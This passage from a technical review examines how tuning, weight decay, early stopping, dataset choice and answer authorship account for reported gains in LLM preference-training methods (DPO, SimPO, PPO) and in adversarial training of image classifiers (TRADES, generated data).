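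| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | Pan and colleagues | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The search in the SimPO paper covered four learning rates for each method, with 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only three values of β for DPO. If the search included every combination, it tested 48 configurations of SimPO and 12 of DPO. Pan and colleagues tried about 20 for SimPO and 15 for DPO. On both of their base models, DPO did best with a β of 0.005, half the lowest value tried in the SimPO paper. DPO may therefore have been somewhat undertuned in that paper, but SimPO still led on base models after the more even search.

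On chat models, DPO came out slightly ahead in the more even search. Pan and colleagues suspect this is because the paired answers in their chat-model data differ less in length, which would reduce the benefit of dividing by length. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2025) likewise reports that DPO and SimPO perform similarly at their best settings but respond differently as the settings get worse.

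So SimPO's last place at 1.5 billion parameters is weak evidence about SimPO in general. The broader finding that most variants do not improve on DPO has stronger support. Of the seven methods in the SimPO paper besides DPO and SimPO, six had lower win rates than DPO on all four models, even though each had its own hyperparameter search. The seventh, R-DPO, which adds a length penalty, beat DPO on some of the models by 0.5 to 2.3 points.

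The largest comparison that tuned each algorithm separately is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025). It covers 17 algorithms, including several from reinforcement learning, and more than 3,500 training runs on models with two billion parameters. Each algorithm was tuned over a grid of three settings, generally with three values each, chosen after discussions with the algorithms' developers. The models summarized Reddit posts and answered prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

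The table gives the win rates of seven methods that learn directly from preferences or ratings. A larger model judged each method's answers against those of the starting model.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| GPO | 64% | 49% |
| DRO | 61% | 58% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| EXO | 51% | 48% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

None of the other six beat DPO on either task. But Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO, which collects new preferences during training, so part of its advantage may come from fresher data. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored 75% on summaries and 68% on the other task.

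Small differences in these results are not meaningful. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so two methods have to differ by about nine points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. The best learning rate was usually the lowest in the main search range, so some algorithms might have improved at a still lower rate.

### From mathematics to safety

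The experiment with 20 methods used mathematics for both training and testing, so it provides no evidence about which loss best prevents harmful behaviour. A model can solve more grade-school mathematics problems and still give dangerous instructions.

Methods can rank differently on truthfulness than on mathematics. Meng and colleagues tested their nine methods on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from their scores, is −0.90 for the Llama 3 chat model, −0.43 and 0.18 for two others, and 0.45 for the fourth. On the Llama 3 chat model, SimPO ranked first on TruthfulQA but seventh on GSM8K. Meng and colleagues note that SimPO does not explicitly address safety and that their training data mainly concern helpfulness.

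The helpfulness and harmlessness task in the 17-algorithm comparison is closer to safety, but it combines the two qualities in one win rate, so a method could raise that rate by making answers more helpful without making them less harmful.

The statistical limits do apply to safety tests. If runs varied as much as DPO's did here, a test with five seeds and a strict correction would miss a six-point reduction in attack success more than half the time. The problem with β can also recur in unlearning, because the losses in NPO and SimNPO are adapted from those in DPO and SimPO. Only SimNPO divides by answer length, so a benchmark that gave both unlearning methods the same β would probably handicap one of them.

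## Preference data, reward models and the comparison of PPO with DPO

DPO variants use different losses, but they can all train on the same pairs of answers. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning method used in early RLHF, also needs several components that DPO does not. Each of these can raise or lower PPO's score, so comparing PPO with DPO involves more choices than comparing two DPO variants.

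### How PPO works

Developers first use the preference pairs to train a reward model r, usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. In the notation of the DPO loss, the reward model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A difference of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

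The language model then writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which limits the policy's drift from the reference model. With a β of 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 counts as only 1.5 if the policy is 150 times as likely to produce it as the reference model is.

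PPO also trains a value network to predict the score an answer will get. The size of each update depends on the advantage, which is roughly how far the actual score exceeds this prediction.

DPO's loss comes from an exact solution of the same objective, but DPO trains only on stored pairs. PPO users have to make at least four further choices:

- the size of the reward model and the data it learns from
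- the prompts for which the language model writes new answers
- the setup of the value network
- whether to rescale rewards or advantages so that they have a similar range in every batch.

### Xu and colleagues' repairs to PPO

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO reported better results for it than for PPO, and *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites that finding. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that DPO often led academic benchmarks, but the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO.

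They first identified a weakness in DPO. Suppose a reference model gives answers A and B each half the time and never gives answer C, and the only training pair prefers A to B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once B has zero probability, even if the model gives C 90% of the time. PPO's KL penalty rules this out. Real reference models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the two methods differ in degree.

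They then changed PPO in three steps. They first normalised the advantages, then enlarged the batches, and then slowly updated the reference model towards the model being trained. The table compares the results with those of DPO and iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects and labels new answers from the model. The dialogue score comes from a separate reward model, and the programming score is the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts.

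| Version | Dialogue | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |
| DPO | 0.611 | – |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% |

On programming, these details determined which method did better. Baseline PPO was 16 points behind iterative DPO, while the final version of PPO was 10 points ahead. On dialogue, baseline PPO already led DPO by 0.095, and the three changes added only 0.012.

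The data made a large difference to DPO's safety results. Xu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers labeled for helpfulness and safety.

| Version | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| After extra training on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
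| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra training on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The changes to DPO's data and starting model reduced PPO's safety lead from 44 points to less than 4, but the last filter made DPO much less helpful. The paper's main comparison appears to use this DPO run, since the scores are identical, and compares it with PPO without the extra training. In that comparison, PPO looks slightly safer and much more helpful. Without the last filter, DPO would have looked more helpful than that PPO run but clearly less safe. When both methods had the extra training, PPO led on both measures.

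### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the components of preference training separately. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and averaged results over 11 benchmarks in six categories.

They first ran DPO on 14 datasets. The average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The safety score, which combines a test of toxic text with XSTest, ranged from 58.1 to 93.1, compared with 91.8 before training. The worst results came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on pairs of answers.

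The 14 datasets range from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, so size accounts for some of the spread. For the comparison with PPO, Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. They trained each reward model on the same pairs as DPO and also took PPO's prompts from those pairs.

| Dataset | DPO, average | PPO, average | DPO, safety | PPO, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
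| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Among the four datasets of equal size, the choice of data changed DPO's average by 4.3 points, about six times as much. PPO's average safety lead of 2.3 points comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, PPO trailed DPO on safety by 0.2 points on average.

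Better reward models did little to improve the language model's average score. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a wider mix of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the language model trained with it scored 61.6 on average, down from 62.2. A reward model with 70 billion parameters raised the language model's average to 62.8, mostly because its mathematics scores improved.

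The choice of prompts had little effect on Tülu 2. Adding mathematics and programming prompts lowered its average from 62.8 to 62.4. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, however, the same change lowered PPO's average from 65.8 to 58.9, while DPO scored 64.1. A researcher who tested only the mixed prompts on that model would have concluded that DPO was better by about five points.

### Fresh answers or a better objective

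PPO trains on answers the current model has just written, while ordinary DPO trains on a fixed collection. Later work suggests this difference explains much of PPO's advantage. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared DPO with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. When DPO also used fresh answers, the two performed about equally well, and both did much better than DPO on fixed data. Xu and colleagues' results partly agree. Iterative DPO reached a 99.9% safety rate on SafeRLHF but remained much less helpful than PPO.

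Training length can also affect the comparison. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), a model trained with DPO kept getting better at telling preferred from rejected answers in held-out pairs, but the win rate of the answers it generated peaked and then fell. A comparison that stops DPO after a fixed number of steps may therefore miss the best checkpoint.

Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm alone doesn't necessarily improve safety. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) tested three alternatives to GRPO, and none lowered the average safety error. The alternatives were baselines for a new method, so the experimenters had less reason to tune them well.

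### Five datasets with the same DPO training

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, kept DPO training fixed and changed only the dataset. They used five public datasets and averaged each model's results over 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
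| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO dataset | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, final version | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Scores vary by 3.8 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen across the five public datasets. On Llama, the worst dataset produced almost no improvement over the starting model. The datasets differ in size, so the spread reflects both quantity and quality.

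UltraMix is a selection of pairs from all five datasets. Djuhera and colleagues used language models to rate each prompt's quality and difficulty, and a separate reward model to score both answers. In four of the datasets, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer marked as rejected in 20–30% of pairs. UltraMix leaves such pairs out, and its final version is 30% smaller than TuluDPO.

Much of the dataset's lead over TuluDPO appeared only after Djuhera and colleagues had seen the benchmark results. The first version beat TuluDPO by 0.2 points on Llama but did poorly on instruction following and programming, so they added data for those weaknesses and tested again on the same benchmarks. The lead grew to 2.1 points. The final version also beat TuluDPO on six other models, by 1.1 to 1.9 points, so the gain is probably not specific to the two models used for the revision. It could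 still be partly specific to the benchmarks.

None of the 14 benchmarks measures harmful answers or unnecessary refusals. General preference data may also contain little information about safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined more than 5,000 comparisons of clinical answers and found that in 46%, clinicians rated the preferred answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. They rated it lower in only 4%, so most of the 46% were ties.

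### Changing only the labels

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) tested how much the preference labels alone can change a model's refusals. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 chat model with DPO on 443 pairs of answers, labelled in two ways.

A Llama 3.3 model produced one set of labels by judging each answer directly. For the other set, the same model recorded attributes such as the topic and whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, and eight written rules converted these into a verdict. For example, the rules rank refusing a request on a harmless topic below answering it. The two sets differed on 93 pairs, or 21%. The answers, DPO settings and five training seeds were the same for both sets.

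Lyu and Rahmani then measured refusals on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| DPO with the judge's labels | 45.58% | 84.76% |
| DPO with the rule-based labels | 40.47% | 85.01% |
| Difference between the labels, in points | −5.11 | +0.24 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −5.53 to −4.69 | −0.10 to 0.59 |

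Relabelling a fifth of the pairs cut unnecessary refusals by five points, with no detectable change in refusals of toxic prompts. A difference in labels alone could therefore be mistaken for the benefit of a new loss function. Five seeds were enough because the standard deviation between seeds was only about 0.4 points on harmless prompts, much less than in Li's mathematics experiment.

The result does not show that rule-based labels are better in general. Lyu and Rahmani designed this comparison after seeing their main results, and the pairs came from a set selected with the rule-based labeller. Most of the pairs set a helpful answer against an unjustified refusal, which may explain why only refusals of harmless prompts changed. Lyu and Rahmani detected refusals by looking for typical phrases near the start of each answer, so the scores don't measure whether the other answers were helpful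 or harmful. The interval covers variation between seeds but not errors in the labels or differences between models.

### Changing who writes the answers

The source of the answers can matter even more. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts throughout but varied the source of the preferred and rejected answers. After DPO training, they measured how often the model gave a fully harmful answer to 100 harmful requests.

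| Preferred and rejected answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer from the original dataset, rejected from the model itself | 64% | 68% |
| Preferred from GPT-4o, rejected from the model itself | 56% | 66% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, chosen by a reward model | 30% | 39% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 27% | 41% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers, chosen by a reward model | 16% | 29% |

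Training on the model's own answers gave the lowest attack success rate on all six models in the study. Wang and colleagues suggest that when GPT-4o writes every preferred answer, the model can lower its loss by learning GPT-4o's style rather than what is safe. With such data, a simple classifier could separate preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly, and DPO's loss fell close to zero within a few steps.

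The full 48-point range on Llama overstates the effect of authorship, because the method of choosing the better answer also changed. When a reward model chose in both cases, the difference between using all 11 models' answers and using only the model's own was 14 points. Wang and colleagues did not test for unnecessary refusals, so some of the safer models may simply have refused more often.

In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a standard way of selecting DPO pairs raised safety to 100% but lowered accuracy on an over-refusal test to as low as 51.8%. The source of the refusals may also matter. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that human-written refusals made a small language model refuse too often, while refusals the model had generated itself did not.

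Safety results may not depend strongly on the number of preference pairs. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) report that a selected 30,000 of 259,000 pairs (11.6%) recovered most of the safety gain from the full collection.

### Changing only the algorithm

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) compared four algorithms using the same starting model, a seven-billion-parameter Llama, and the same training data, a mix of general instructions and safety examples. The table shows how often each resulting model complied with harmful requests from two datasets not used in training.

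| Method | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 57.9% | 91.4% | – |
| DPO | 12.6% | 2.6% | 0.000001 |
| PPO | 18.0% | 0.4% | 0.00001 |
| KTO | 31.2% | 37.1% | 0.000001 |
| ORPO | 39.0% | 50.1% | 0.000008 |

DPO and PPO were much safer than the other two methods, and each ranked first on one of the datasets. ORPO, which had the highest average in Li's mathematics experiment, was the least safe of the four. All four methods had false refusal rates of at most 2.2% at the same sampling temperature.

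The settings may have contributed to these gaps. Janiak and colleagues report tuning only PPO's KL penalty, which they adjusted after seeing false refusals rise steeply. KTO and ORPO might have done better if their settings had been tuned too. Still, the gap between ORPO and DPO on DataAdvisor is more than 47 points, so tuning would have to make a very large difference to close it.

### Answer length

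Preference data can also raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be longer, the model may learn to write longer answers, and a judge that also prefers length will favor them. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model that always writes the longer answer wins 60% of those comparisons without being any better. This is why AlpacaEval 2 has a length correction.

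The algorithm affects how much of this tendency a model learns. Janiak and colleagues' instruction data generally favoured longer answers. DPO and KTO often made the model wordier than it had been before preference training, while PPO tended to make it more concise. However, an earlier PPO model trained on the instruction data without the safety examples had become wordy, so the safety examples may have counteracted the preference for length.

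Wang and colleagues ran a controlled test of the effect of length, measuring attack success instead of win rates. In their pairs of original and self-generated answers, the rejected answers were much longer on average than the preferred ones. When they retrained on data adjusted to make the average lengths similar, attack success went from 51% to 49%, a difference well within chance for 100 requests. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain why these pairs produced unsafe models, but the same adjustment could still have changed a judged win rate.

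## Early stopping, weight decay and extra data in adversarial training

Adversarial training of image classifiers is older than preference training, and researchers checked early how much of its progress came from new losses. Two studies from 2020 attributed most of the reported gains to early stopping and weight decay. The largest improvements since then have come with more training images and bigger networks.

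### An attack inside every training step

Most research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. An attacker may usually change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Adversarial training is a min-max problem in which the inner problem is to find the permitted change δ that most increases the loss, and the outer problem is to train the weights θ to reduce that loss.

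Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The basic method, which Madry and colleagues published in 2018, approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$\delta_{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),y\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every colour value by α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the clip keeps the total change within ε. Suppose α is 2, ε is 8, and one value starts at 120. If raising it keeps increasing the loss, it goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there. After about ten steps, the optimizer works on the outer problem, updating the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image.

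TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, was for a time the best-known improvement. Its loss has separate terms for accuracy and stability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}}=\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term trains the model on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in its predictions under attack, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

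### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that computing it exactly is generally infeasible, so researchers attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might have succeeded where theirs failed.

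Croce and colleagues therefore built a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. The choice of attack can change a conclusion. In a 2020 experiment, stopping the inner search early during training raised accuracy on unaltered images by four points. It barely changed accuracy under PGD but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some TRADES runs look much more robust under PGD than under AutoAttack, although other runs with the same settings do not.

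### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that prolonged adversarial training can make test results worse, which usually doesn't happen in ordinary image classification. They ran the basic method on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust error, the share of test images that the model gets wrong under attack, fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut but rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

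They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets.

| Dataset and attack | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each colour value | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the whole change (L2) | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, limit on each colour value | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers), limit on each colour value | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| ImageNet, limit on each colour value | 62.7% | 85.5% |

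The L2 setting limits the Euclidean length of the attacker's whole change instead of the change to each value. Early stopping reduced robust error in this setting from 31.1% to 28.4%.

These differences matter because TRADES was published with early stopping and the basic method was not. According to Rice and colleagues, TRADES relied heavily on an earlier checkpoint, the one with the best robust performance on the test set, to reach its reported error of 43.4%. They reran its public code to the end of a longer schedule, which lets us roughly compare the effect of the loss with that of the stopping point.

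| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES, rerun by Rice and colleagues | 44.1% | 50.6% |

The choice of stopping point changed robust error by 6.5 to 8.2 points, while the choice of loss changed it by about one point. Comparing an early-stopped TRADES model with a basic model from the end of training would therefore make TRADES appear more than seven points better.

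The attacks behind these four figures may differ slightly in strength. Rice and colleagues also tested the early-stopped basic method against the same 20-step attack as the TRADES paper, and its robust error was 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% published for TRADES. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent gains from newer algorithms.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test-set performance makes a method look better than it is, but only slightly in this case. Rice and colleagues found that a smaller network had a robust error of 46.9% when they chose its checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images, and 46.7% when they chose it using the test set. Training to the end with other common remedies for overfitting, including weight penalties and two ways of altering the training images, did no better than early stopping.

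### Weight decay

It remained unclear why TRADES had no advantage over the older loss when both methods stopped early. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked through the papers and code and found that TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues had used 0.0005 for the basic method.

Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 methods on CIFAR-10, including one of their own. The table shows eight of these methods, identified by first author.

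| Method | Epochs | Learning rate at the start | Batch size | Weight decay | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry (2018) | 200 | 0.1 | 128 | 0.0002 | No |
| Zhang (2019), TRADES | 76 | 0.1 | 128 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| Carmon (2019) | 100 | 0.1 | 256 | 0.0005 | No |
| Alayrac (2019) | 64 | 0.2 | 128 | 0.0005 | No |
| Atzmon (2019) | 100 | 0.01 | 32 | 0.0001 | No |
| Rice (2020) | 200 | 0.1 | 128 | 0.0005 | Yes |
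| Ding (2020) | 128 | 0.3 | 128 | 0.0002 | No |
| Pang (2020) | 200 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.0001 | No |

Of the 21 methods, four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Only two stopped training early. The TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops one epoch later, close to when robust error tends to be lowest.

Pang and colleagues then trained the basic method with each weight decay and kept the best checkpoint from each run. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.4% with 0.0001, 48.7% with 0.0002 and 52.2% with 0.0005. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed between 85.9% and 86.1%, so a developer who tuned weight decay on that measure would have had no reason to prefer any of the three values.

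They also retrained TRADES, so readers can separate the effect of the loss from that of weight decay. All four models in the next table have the same architecture.

| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

TRADES beat the basic method when both used the same weight decay, by 2.2 points at one setting and 1.6 at the other. But the basic method with the larger weight decay beat TRADES with the smaller one by 1.3 points. Rice and colleagues compared almost exactly these two setups and found a similar difference of 1.1 points. Their finding that early stopping alone closes the gap between the methods was therefore partly due to a confound, the difference in weight decay.

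The new loss did have a modest benefit. At the larger weight decay, TRADES gained 1.6 points of robust accuracy but lost 2.0 points on unaltered images, a trade some users would not want.

The gap between the original models was much larger. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the released model of Madry and colleagues scores 44.04% and the TRADES model scores 53.08%, a difference of nine points between networks of the same design. The basic method reached 52.19% on that design with early stopping and a weight decay of 0.0005, so training choices can account for about eight of the nine points.

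Weight decay and early stopping probably help for related reasons. Pang and colleagues observed that models with a smaller weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. Cutting the learning rate before overfitting began did not fully compensate. In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), both techniques reduced the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images.

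Weight decay affects some methods more than others. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added only 1.1 and 1.4 points for two faster forms of adversarial training. Batch size and learning rate also mattered. With a batch size of 512 and an unchanged learning rate, the basic method's accuracy under PGD fell from 56.6% to 50.2%. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size brought accuracy back to 55.5%.

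### Real and generated images

Rice and colleagues found that extra data was the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping. They took 500,000 unlabelled images from a large web collection, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and added them to the training set. With the same basic loss, the lowest robust error on a small network fell from 46.7% to 40.2%.

That figure is somewhat lucky because it is the minimum of a noisy series. Robust error in this run fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch and averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs. The best trial of a long search benefits from chance in the same way.

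Leaderboard results also suggest a large benefit. Carmon and colleagues popularised this use of unlabelled images in 2019, and their model scores 59.53% on RobustBench, 6.5 points more than TRADES. They also used the larger weight decay, but when Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with that value, its best score was 54.64%, so weight decay explains only a small part of the difference.

In a cleaner test from 2020, Gowal and other researchers trained the same large network by the same method with and without extra real images. The entry with the extra images scored 65.87% and the one without them scored 57.14%, so the images added 8.7 points.

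Croce and colleagues flag extra data on the leaderboard because it gives "a clear advantage" in both ordinary and robust accuracy. Models that used additional real images get a tick, and the rest get a cross. This worked well until researchers began generating training images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained image generators only on the original training set, then added the generated images to that set. One of their models, trained with 100 million generated images, scores 66.10%, slightly more than the 2020 model with real extra images.

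Models trained on generated images get a cross in the extra-data column, with a note below the title giving the number of images. This is defensible because the generator was not trained on outside photographs, but it means that models with a cross can differ greatly in how much training data they used. The top entry, at 73.71%, has a cross and used 300 million generated images. The highest score among entries with a cross and no such note is 58.09%. Both remain when a reader filters the table for models without extra data, although the gap of more than 15 points between them largely reflects data, and also network size.

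### A record without a new loss

The model at the top of the table comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used the TRADES loss throughout and varied the size of the network, the number of generated images and the quality of those images. They measured quality by FID, where lower is better. From these runs they fitted a formula for the test loss, which simplifies to

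$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{b}}{D^{d}}+E\,(1+F)^{e}$$

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and F their FID. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. More images shrink the middle term but leave the last one unchanged, so a developer with poor images eventually reaches a floor that only better images can lower.

They used the formula to help decide how to divide computing power between a larger network and more images. Their best model beat the previous record by almost three points, and a smaller one beat it by half a point. They also tuned the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data, which may account for a little of the gain.

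The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and computing power developers use. In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar ceiling for people, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class. Matching human performance by scale alone would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and they concluded that further progress needs better algorithms and architectures.

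### Newer losses under matched settings

The leaderboard is no longer a good guide to recent work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models in the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 table in July 2026, none published after 2024. Evidence about newer losses therefore has to come from the papers that introduced them.

Many of these papers now share a training setup. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) and *Robust Alignment* (2026) both use a weight decay of 0.0005, a batch size of 128 and the 110-epoch schedule of Pang and colleagues. They switch to 200 epochs for comparisons with the best existing methods.

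Using the same training settings for every method removes the confound in the original TRADES comparison, but researchers can still tune the loss weights of some methods better than others. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay for every method, but it tunes the weight of its own new term on validation data and leaves the older methods at their published values. Researchers usually run TRADES with its recommended β of 6, as in *SORA* (2026), even though the best β may be different when the weight decay has changed.

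Whether a new loss helps also depends on the amount of data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares several recent methods with and without generated images. The paper's own method, DRA, adds a term that pulls the classifier's internal states towards those of an image generator. IKL, from 2024, is a revised form of the KL term. Within each row of the table, the methods use the same architecture and number of generated images.

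| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Baseline | With IKL | With DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no generated images | 55.27% | 57.15% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 million generated images | 67.31% | 67.75% | 67.86% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt, no generated images | 49.40% | – | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt, 4 million generated images | 54.34% | – | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT, no generated images | 51.62% | – | 52.95% |
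| ImageNet, ViT, 4 million generated images | 54.88% | – | 55.53% |

On CIFAR-10, the new terms added about two points without generated images but only about half a point with 20 million of them. The baseline was 12 points higher with the generated images, but it also trained for 2,400 epochs instead of 200 and used a slightly shallower network, so not all of that gain comes from the images.

The gains may shrink because new losses and extra images both reduce robust overfitting, so a model that has plenty of images has less left to gain from a new loss. This is not a general rule, since on ImageNet DRA kept nearly all of its advantage on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, but lost half of it on ViT, a transformer.

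Longer training can raise robust accuracy about as much as a new method does. With one million generated images on CIFAR-10, extending the baseline's training from 400 to 800 epochs raised its robust accuracy from 63.35% to 63.96%. DRA reached 64.09% in 400 epochs, so it saved training time but beat the longer baseline run by only 0.13 percentage points.

DRA also depends on which network supplies the internal states. When Huang and colleagues replaced the image generator with a classifier trained on noisy images, robust accuracy dropped to 62.62%, below the baseline. The generator is a form of auxiliary data, and swapping it changed robust accuracy about twice as much as adding DRA had.

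However, robust accuracy against the training attack understates DRA's benefits. With 20 million generated images, DRA raised accuracy by 0.7 points on unaltered images and by 1.5 points against L2 attacks, which were not used in training. The first gain matters because robust models tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel estimates that on CIFAR-10 they score 7.6 points lower on average than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

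*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the broadest recent comparison of losses, tuned every configuration separately. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets with either the basic loss or TRADES, using the same training attack for both. It then tested each model on unaltered images, three kinds of attack and common distortions such as blur.

TRADES did better than the basic loss overall, most clearly on large networks. On one small convolutional network, average accuracy across all datasets and tests was 49% with TRADES and 43% with the basic loss. On transformers, the two losses performed about equally well. A comparison on a single architecture could therefore have found either a useful improvement or none.

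The length of fine-tuning made a larger difference. The best configuration averaged 66% after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, while the best with only five epochs averaged 41%. The experimenters limited the computation for each configuration, not the number of trials, so they could try fewer settings for networks that needed more computation to train. These results also concern fine-tuning on small datasets. An advantage for TRADES there is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that new losses helped more on CIFAR-10 without generated images.

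## Experimental designs that separate a method from its settings

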